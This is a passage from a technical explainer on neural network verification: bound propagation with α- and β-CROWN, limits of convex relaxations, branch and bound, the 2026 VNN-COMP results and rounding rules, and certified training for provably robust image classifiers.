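α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically using gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes all the slopes a little in the direction that improves the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the search can stop at any time, and poor slopes make the bound less precise but still sound. α-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition. According to its developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the tool adjusts the slopes for the hidden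 layers' limits and those for the final bound together. The calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly.

### Why the error grows with depth

The longer example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang feeds $h_1$ and $h_2$ into a second hidden layer, where one unit receives $h_1 + 3h_2$. The true maximum of this sum is 6, at the input (1, −1). Linear bounds give an upper bound of 7 and intervals give 8, although both methods gave the exact range of every ReLU's input in the first layer.

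Errors like this feed on themselves, because the limits for one layer determine the lines for the next. The upper line is furthest from the true value at $z = 0$, where it is too high by

$$\frac{-u\,l}{u - l}$$

Approximating a ReLU adds an error of up to 0.5 when its input range is −1 to 1, and up to 1 when the range is −2 to 2. If the computed range is twice as wide as it should be, the added error doubles, and the next layer's weights can magnify it further. Limits that are too wide can also make a stable ReLU look unstable. If its input really ranges from 0.1 to 3 but the computed range is −0.5 to 3.6, the method approximates the ReLU unnecessarily.

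Salman and colleagues add a less obvious cause of loose bounds. The bounds on a layer treat its units separately, as if any combination of values within them could occur. Backward substitution tracks many dependencies between units, but it still approximates each ReLU over its own input range, regardless of the other units' values.

### The convex relaxation barrier

A relaxation replaces a hard constraint with a looser one that is easier to compute with and still allows every true value. It is convex if the set of points it allows contains the straight line between any two of them. For a single ReLU, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines $h = 0$ and $h = z$. Intervals, zonotope bands and pairs of lines all contain this triangle. Salman and colleagues used this to bring the fast methods of the time into one framework, and showed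 that none can give better bounds than the triangle. Methods that solve the dual problem, a reformulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound, have the same limit.

Salman and colleagues measured how much room for improvement was left below that limit by computing the best bounds that triangles allow. They solved linear programs (optimisation problems with only linear constraints) to bound every hidden unit, then solved more to bound the score differences. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

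The table shows some of the results for handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Each figure is a percentage of test images. The attack gives a lower bound on the share of images that the network gets wrong, with or without an alteration, and the relaxations give an upper bound. Two of the exact solver's results are ranges because it left some cases unresolved under its one-hour limit.

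| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Wrong without alteration | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bounds | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For provability | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The best triangle bounds are tighter than the fast ones, but they close only a small part of the gap. For the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver certified at least 27% of the test images that no triangle bound could. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with the attack alone, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

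Salman and colleagues also estimated the smallest change that alters the label, though only for ten images from each data set. For the digit networks not trained for provability, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change the attack found. The third row of the table shows that the barrier has little effect on some networks. Engineers can produce such networks by using the bounds during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

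The small classifier shows why a better relaxation of single ReLUs cannot help. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1 and should return 1, but the triangle allows each to return 1.5, which again gives class B a score of 3. The triangle allows this value because it is a mixture of two points on the ReLU's actual graph: three quarters of the point where the ReLU receives and returns 2, and one quarter of the point where it receives −2 and returns 0. For $h_1$, three quarters of the mixture must come from the input (1, 1), and for $h_2$, three quarters must come from (1, −1). No single mixture of inputs can meet both requirements, but a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot rule out both returning 1.5 at once.

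### Ways round the barrier

One remedy is to relate each ReLU to the separate values that enter its sum and not just to the total. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea, and its fast version gives better bounds than the best possible method based on triangles. In the small classifier with radius 1, both inputs are at most 1 and at least −1, so

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) \le 1 + x_2 \qquad\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$$

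Adding the two gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, which matches the exact maximum and proves the classifier robust. The triangle's upper line for $h_1$ is $1 + (x_1 + x_2)/2$, the average of the valid bounds $1 + x_1$ and $1 + x_2$, so it is never tighter than the lower of those bounds.

Multi-neuron relaxations instead enclose the joint values of several ReLUs in the same layer. For the two ReLUs of the small classifier, they include the constraint

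$$h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$$

It holds whether both ReLUs are active (the left side is then $2x_1$), one is active or neither is. It also limits class B's score to 2. Describing the joint values of a large group exactly takes far too many constraints, so practical tools consider small groups.

A verifier can also add such constraints, called cutting planes, one by one. Each cuts off part of the relaxed region without removing any true values. The constraint above cuts off the false combination in which both ReLUs return 1.5 at (1, 0). Two components of α,β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, let bound propagation use cutting planes without calling a general-purpose solver for every bound.

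Semidefinite programming, which is more powerful but slower than linear programming, can also capture interactions between units. It represents a ReLU by the quadratic equation $h(h - z) = 0$, together with $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, and then relaxes the equation. According to Salman and colleagues, the resulting relaxation is sometimes tighter than the triangle relaxation and sometimes looser.

### What relaxations can express

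Many different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation gives tighter bounds for some of them than for others. But even for the absolute value, no ReLU network gives exact interval bounds on every input range. For example, $|x|$ can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When $x$ is between −1 and 1, each ReLU can reach 1, so intervals bound the sum by 2 instead of 1.

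*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a similar result for classification. For some data set of three points on a line, every ReLU network has a valid robustness property that intervals cannot prove. This result depends on certifying regions that come arbitrarily close to each other, but for networks with one hidden layer, intervals can fail even when there is a gap between the regions. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output 1 or −1 at each point and keep the sign within a radius of 0.5. With nine or more points, intervals cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer, although networks that meet the requirement exist.

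Mirman and colleagues suggest that these limits help explain why provably robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. That is possible, but an earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, gives a reason to doubt it. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive error, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds correct to within that error. If there is a gap between the classes, an accurate and provably robust deep network therefore exists, though it may be huge and training may not find it.

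Baader and colleagues compared the other relaxations in the same way. For functions of one input that consist of straight pieces, the results are:

| Relaxation | Functions for which some network has exact bounds |
|---|---|
| Intervals | All that only rise or only fall |
| Linear bounds or triangles | Also all that bend only upwards |
| Multi-neuron relaxations | All |

No relaxation that treats one neuron at a time can exactly bound even the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network computes it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every other finite ReLU network for this function also gives inexact bounds. Around some point where the inputs are equal, every ReLU in such a network either stays on one side of zero or switches exactly where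 $x_1 = x_2$. They showed that one can then replace the whole network with the obvious one without loosening the bounds, which are inexact even for the obvious network. The failure is odd because the function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of the region gives its exact range.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that a joint relaxation of one ReLU and its layer's inputs is enough for exact bounds on this network. But they proved that multi-neuron relaxations have their own barrier, even with the tightest possible convex relaxation of every layer.

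In their example, both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the first layer computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5) \qquad\qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5)$$

The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The input (−1, −1) produces the hidden values (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). No input produces their midpoint, (1, 1), but every convex set that contains both points also contains it. The output there would be 0, whereas the true minimum is 1. Later layers cannot correct the error, because the convex set does not distinguish hidden values that some input produces from those that none does. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error as large as one likes.

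Relaxing several layers together does not remove the barrier. If a method covers any fixed share of the layers short of all of them, one can insert layers that copy their inputs until the two parts of the example are too far apart for the method to cover both at once. Relaxing the whole network at once would be exact, but computing that relaxation is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues formalised all their proofs in Lean.

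They also proved that for every ReLU network and region there is an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires knowing that range beforehand. A more practical way to make a relaxation complete is to split the region into cases until the bounds on each are exact. Relaxing whole layers jointly never needs more cases than relaxing neurons individually, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer.

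## Splitting into cases, and how large a network can be verified

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too loose for a proof, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive, bounds the two cases separately, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. It stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

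### Three cases instead of four

For the small classifier with radius 1, linear bounds limit class B's score to 3, but the proof needs a limit below 2.5. Suppose the verifier splits on $h_1$. If $h_1$ is inactive, only $h_2$ contributes to the score:

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \;\le\; 2$$

That closes the case. If $h_1$ is active, it equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly, but $h_2$ still needs its upper line:

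$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; (x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \;\le\; 3$$

This is no better than before, because at the input (1, 1) the line allows $h_2$ to be 1 when its true value is 0. Splitting on $h_2$ removes the error.

| Case | Bound on class B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | Split on $h_1$ |
| $h_1$ inactive | 2 | Proved |
| $h_1$ active | 3 | Split on $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | 2 | Proved |
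| Both active | 2 | Proved |

Three cases are enough, whereas the proof by hand went through all four combinations. The saving is much larger in bigger networks. If 300 ReLUs could switch and a case closes after ten splits, the verifier need not check the $2^{290}$ combinations of the other 290.

The method is complete because there are only finitely many unstable ReLUs to split on. Once it has split on all of them, the network is linear within each case and needs no relaxation. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem. A verifier that runs out of time can report the worst bound among its remaining cases, which is valid for the whole region and usually tighter than its initial bound.

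Some tools split the input region instead. For the small classifier, cutting the range of $x_1$ at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes. Linear bounds limit class B's score on these boxes to 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves the claim. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, like those for aircraft, but it is impractical for a small colour photograph because halving the range of every input once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

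### How β-CROWN uses the splits

If $h_1$ is inactive, it equals zero, and every input with $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ is ruled out. Bound propagation by itself uses only the first fact. That was enough for the small classifier, but in general it wastes information.

Suppose that in the case where $h_1$ is inactive, backward substitution limits some score to $2x_1 + x_2$. Over the whole square, this expression reaches 3 at (1, 1). But (1, 1) does not belong to the case, and the highest value within the case is 1, at (1, −1). A linear-programming solver would take the condition into account, but such solvers are slow on large networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead add a multiple of the condition to the expression:

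$$2x_1 + x_2 - \beta\,(x_1 + x_2) \qquad \text{with } \beta \ge 0$$

Within the case, $x_1 + x_2$ is never positive, so the extra term can only raise the expression, which remains a valid upper bound for any $\beta \ge 0$. With $\beta = 1$ the expression simplifies to $x_1$, whose maximum over the square is 1. Other choices can give looser bounds: $\beta = 0.5$ gives 2, and $\beta = 3$ gives 3 again.

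β-CROWN has one such multiplier for every split. It adjusts them by gradient ascent, just as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, and a few steps are usually enough. With the best multipliers and slopes, the result equals what a linear-programming solver would find from the same limits on the hidden units. β-CROWN can also tighten those limits along the way, so Wang and colleagues generally get better bounds than the solver does.

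The multipliers also handle cases that contain no inputs. If a third hidden unit receives $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, it cannot be active while $h_1$ is inactive, but a verifier that ignores the conditions would not detect this and might never close the case. If both conditions get the same multiplier β, the terms with $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel and the bound on the score falls by $0.5\beta$. A large enough β pushes the bound below any threshold and closes the case.

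The choice of which ReLU to split on can greatly affect the number of cases, but it does not affect whether a proof is correct. A common rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the best. Another rule, filtered smart branching, computes the bounds that a few of BaBSR's top candidates would give and uses those bounds to choose among them.

A graphics processor can bound many cases at once, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelise. On a common benchmark of small colour photographs, β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

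The tool α,β-CROWN combines these multipliers with the optimised slopes and the cutting planes described earlier. It can also split on functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid, and uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks. In 2025, its developers added a method that removes parts of a case where no counterexample can lie. They say, in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, that this more than halved the running time of stability proofs for controllers. The tool won the competition in 2021, 2025 and 2026.

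### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP, every tool gets the same network files and specifications, and runs on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with a GPU or one with more CPU cores. Each instance has its own time limit, and there is no bonus for speed. The organisers add up a tool's points on each benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track consists of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, so the highest possible score is 2,400.

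Ladner and colleagues report these results for the 3,373 instances of the main track:

| Tool | Score | Solved | Answered "holds" | Found a counterexample | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
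| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. Of the 209 that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 199 come from six benchmarks with image classifiers. These percentages do not tell us how many ordinary robustness questions a verifier can answer, because proposers often remove the easy ones. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, some of them with collaborators, and a member of the Vibecheck team helped propose three others.

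SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. It runs a standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference is due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor. Still, a larger gap in proofs makes sense, because a proof has to cover the entire region, while one counterexample is enough to refute a property.

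Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they told the AI what they wanted and let it write the program. It combines most of the known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programs, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The two also work on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh. AI can thus already write a verifier nearly as good as the best one, which a university group has developed for years. However, Vibecheck could draw on that group's published methods.

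### Network size

The networks range from a few hundred parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. A selection of benchmarks shows how little size has to do with difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
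| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Of the three benchmarks with the largest networks, one has only two inputs and another has only five. The lattice networks also contain many zero weights, because their proposer had to convert them to a format that most tools can read.

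VGG-16 is a well-known classifier for ordinary photographs that takes 150,528 input values per image, but many specifications in its verification benchmark let only some of those values change. When Stanley Bak introduced the benchmark, its properties ranged from a change to a single pixel to changes in about 95,000 values, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). It could not cover changes to the whole image because the software that read the specifications had trouble with them. The 2026 description extends the range to all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 instances in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in 17 to 19 minutes each. Those three are probably the ones in which the most values vary. The 18 proofs cover only selected changes to a few photographs, so they do not establish a certified accuracy for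 VGG-16.

The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of their instances. Fixing a transformer's ReLUs does not make it linear, because its attention mechanism multiplies values that both depend on the input and applies an exponential function to the results. The proposers had already simplified the networks to two or three layers, and these networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the transformer instances had a limit of 100 seconds and the VGG-16 ones about 20 minutes, but most of the VGG-16 proofs would have fitted into 100 seconds.

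The ReluSplitter benchmark shows the same thing more directly. It rewrites the network in an existing problem so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but makes it harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT, which had solved every problem about the original aircraft networks, solved 78%. This fits the earlier finding by Tjeng and colleagues that unstable ReLUs matter more than network size. But even networks trained to be verifiable cause many timeouts.

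Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. It is about 13 million times as large as the vision transformers, which have a more similar architecture. The competition therefore offers no evidence that such models can be verified. These ratios do not prove that verification is impossible, since size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

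### Wrong answers

The last column of the results table counts answers that the organisers rejected. It includes both false proofs and reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so it overstates how often tools prove false statements. For example, Agate's developer attributes its 955 errors to a last-minute bug, since fixed, in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single error was probably also an invalid counterexample, because no other tool settled that instance, so nobody could have refuted a proof.

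The penalty for an error is 150 points, so a tool needs 15 correct answers to make up for one. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances but made 86 errors and scored zero for the benchmark. Without its penalties, it would have come third overall instead of fourth.

An absence of penalties is limited evidence that a tool's answers are correct, because the organisers notice a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most promising samples for the highest and lowest outputs, and can answer "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. SobolBox still got the full 100 points on two benchmarks, and the organisers counted 204 of its "holds" answers as correct, which they may well be, although SobolBox proved none of them.

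Something similar could happen on the vision transformers. ACT answered "holds" on all 200 instances, often within about a second, while no other tool solved more than 123. The proposers removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have been right every time, but the results do not show whether it was. The benchmark accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost.

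The competition therefore includes tests designed to catch errors. One uses the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, for which the right answers are known in advance. Four tools, including the top two, got all 100 right. Another is SoundnessBench, where some properties have hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. A tool that treats a failed attack as a proof would get many of these properties wrong. Vibecheck settled 53 of the 60 instances without an error. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, settled 59 and made its only error on the remaining one.

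### Rounding

Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could violate the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For the small classifier with radius 1.24996, class B scores at most 2.49992 within the region, so class A always wins. But the input (1.25, 0), which is 0.00004 outside the region, gives class B a score of 2.5 and ties it with class A. With a tolerance on the inputs, one tool could prove the property while another refuted it.

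Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and proves wrong any tool that answered "holds". If the output falls short by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot count against another tool's proof. At radius 1.24996, the input (1.24996, 0) would fall into this category, because class B's score is only 0.00008 short of a tie. A tool can therefore still earn points for answering that a true statement is false. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the program that runs the network also makes rounding errors.

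Rounding can enter in two places. The first is the verifier, which rounds when it computes its bounds, so a bound may come out slightly too low. A tool can prevent this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this respect on ordinary processors. It ran on a machine with one in 2025, but in 2026 they chose a machine with a graphics processor, for which they do not make the same claim.

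The network also rounds when it runs, and the result depends on the order of the operations. The earlier example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, gives 1 even in single precision if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues show that even interval arithmetic and its variants do not guarantee bounds that hold for every output the deployed network can produce. They also argue that such a guarantee takes considerably more computation.

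One alternative is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this with specifications that cover the program's rounding. This approach can also catch errors in the code, which ordinary network verifiers do not examine. The paper tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on a benchmark of 912 verification problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. The largest of these networks has 170,000 parameters, about 800 times fewer than VGG-16.

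### Proofs that another program can check

Users normally have to take the answer "holds" on trust. A verifier can instead write down its proof, as Marabou already does with some of its features switched off. For the small classifier with radius 1, the whole proof fits into three lines:

| Case | Reason |
|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | $h_1 + h_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \le 2$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $h_1 + h_2 = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ |
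| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$ |

A checker only has to confirm that the three cases cover the square and that each inequality is correct, no matter how the verifier chose its splits or whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. For β-CROWN, the record could contain the splits and the slopes and multipliers for each case. Any permitted values give a valid bound, so a checker could recompute each bound once with exact fractions and skip the search for good values.

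The proof record grows with the number of cases, and exact fractions are much slower to compute with than rounded numbers, so proofs for hard instances could take very long to check. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. This would expose SobolBox's guesses and most bugs in verifiers. It would not solve rounding problems in the deployed network, because the proofs still concern exact arithmetic.

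## Training networks so that robustness can be proved

Verifiers can prove very little about most networks, even ones that withstand attacks well. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used adversarial examples to train a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the network classified 73% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Yet a verifier with ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of a sample of 500, leaving most of the images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

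A second network of the same shape was trained to make proofs easier, a method called certified training. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that it classified correctly and the verifier certified, was 64.4% on the same 500 images.

### The training objective

Ordinary training lowers the average of a loss $L(f(x), y)$, a number that is small when the correct label $y$ scores much higher than the others. To make a network robust, one would instead lower the average of the worst loss in the region around each training example:

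$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and biases, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the examples. Finding the inner maximum is as hard as exact verification, so every practical method replaces it with something easier to compute. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which may be lower than the true maximum, while certified training uses an upper bound on the maximum.

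The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on how far the correct label leads each of the others. Bound propagation supplies a lower limit $\underline{m}_k$ on the lead over each wrong label $k$. Putting these limits into the formula for cross-entropy gives a loss that the network cannot exceed anywhere in the region:

$$L_{\mathrm{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_k}\Big)$$

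The training program can calculate how each weight affects this bound and change the weights to lower it.

Suppose that one weight $w$ in the small classifier can vary, so that $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + w x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - w x_2)$. For any $w$ between 0 and 1, class B's true maximum within radius 1 is 2, so the classifier is robust, but the interval bound is $2(1 + w)$. At the original $w = 1$, the bound is 4, which is too high for a proof. Certified training therefore pushes $w$ down, and when $w$ is below 0.25, the bound is under 2.5 and even intervals prove robustness.

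This can reduce accuracy. At the input (0, 3), class B scores 3 with $w = 1$ but only 0.6 with $w = 0.2$, so the answer changes from B to A. If B was right, the change that made the proof easier also made the classifier wrong on this input.

### From linear bounds to mixed losses

Two papers from 2018 included such bounds in training. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang) used a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter) used linear bounds, which also work for deeper networks.

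Later that year, Gowal and colleagues trained with plain intervals, which take much less computation. To keep training stable, they started with the ordinary loss and a radius of zero, then slowly increased the radius and the weight of $L_{\mathrm{ver}}$. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, combines intervals for the hidden layers with CROWN's linear bounds for the output, and shifts to intervals alone as training proceeds.

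Networks trained this way are easy to verify but not very accurate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes two newer methods that combine interval bounds with adversarial training. SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only for a small box containing the input it finds. In the original small classifier, an attack within radius 1 might find (1, 0). A box with a half-width of 0.4 and this point on its edge gives an interval bound of 2.8 on class B's score, compared with 4 for the whole square.

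The other method, MTL-IBP, adds the two losses:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{ver}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case any more. The certificates are still sound, because they come from a verifier that runs after training.

The weight $\alpha$ can be very small. De Palma used 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 but 0.004 at 2/255, where MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of about 63%. Adversarial training alone ($\alpha = 0$) gave the 1.2% mentioned above.

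### Why loose bounds can train better

Tighter relaxations prove more about a finished network, but they are not necessarily better for training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same handwritten-digit classifier with five relaxations and measured how many test images they could certify at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The tightness score reflects how much each relaxation can certify on an ordinarily trained network.

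| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only for ReLUs that can switch) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation, intervals, gave the best result. hBox certifies everything that intervals certify, so it would do at least as well as intervals on the best interval-trained network. The result with hBox is therefore worse because training fails to find a network that good, not because none exists.

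Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make the search harder. One is discontinuity. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to $u$, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 if $u$ is at most 1, and slope 1 if $u$ is larger. When $u$ rises from 1 to 1.001, the lower bound on the ReLU's output jumps from 0 to −1, although the true minimum stays at 0. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which does not reflect such jumps. CROWN, hBox and the combination of intervals with CROWN all have this problem.

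The other property is sensitivity. The slopes of the bounding lines depend on the weights, so the final bound can vary in complicated ways even over small changes in the weights. Interval bounds are continuous and much less sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports the view that the problem with training on tight relaxations is the search for good weights. Other researchers had suggested that these relaxations restrict the network too much. The paper's method smooths out jumps in the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. With smoothing, tight relaxations beat the best existing methods on the same network architecture in many settings.

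### Accuracy with and without certificates

One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues give these results for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The photographs in TinyImageNet are somewhat larger than those in CIFAR-10 and fall into 200 classes.

| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
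|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. At 2/255, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. The true share of robustly classified images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the normal network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

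De Palma compared certified training with adversarial training on the same architecture. The certified figures come from the first 500 test images and the others from the full test sets, so small differences between the two kinds of figures mean little.

| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
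| | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | Certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

Networks trained to be certifiable have lower standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarially trained ones, by about 7 percentage points at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 23 at 8/255. They also do slightly worse under attack, so someone who cares only about known attacks would choose adversarial training. Networks trained purely for accuracy do better than both on unaltered images, and large ones passed 99% on CIFAR-10 years ago.

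Published results in this field are probably somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly choose training settings using the same test images on which they report results. When Kaulen and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of the training images for choosing settings, the results were almost always worse. Part of that drop may come from training on fewer images.

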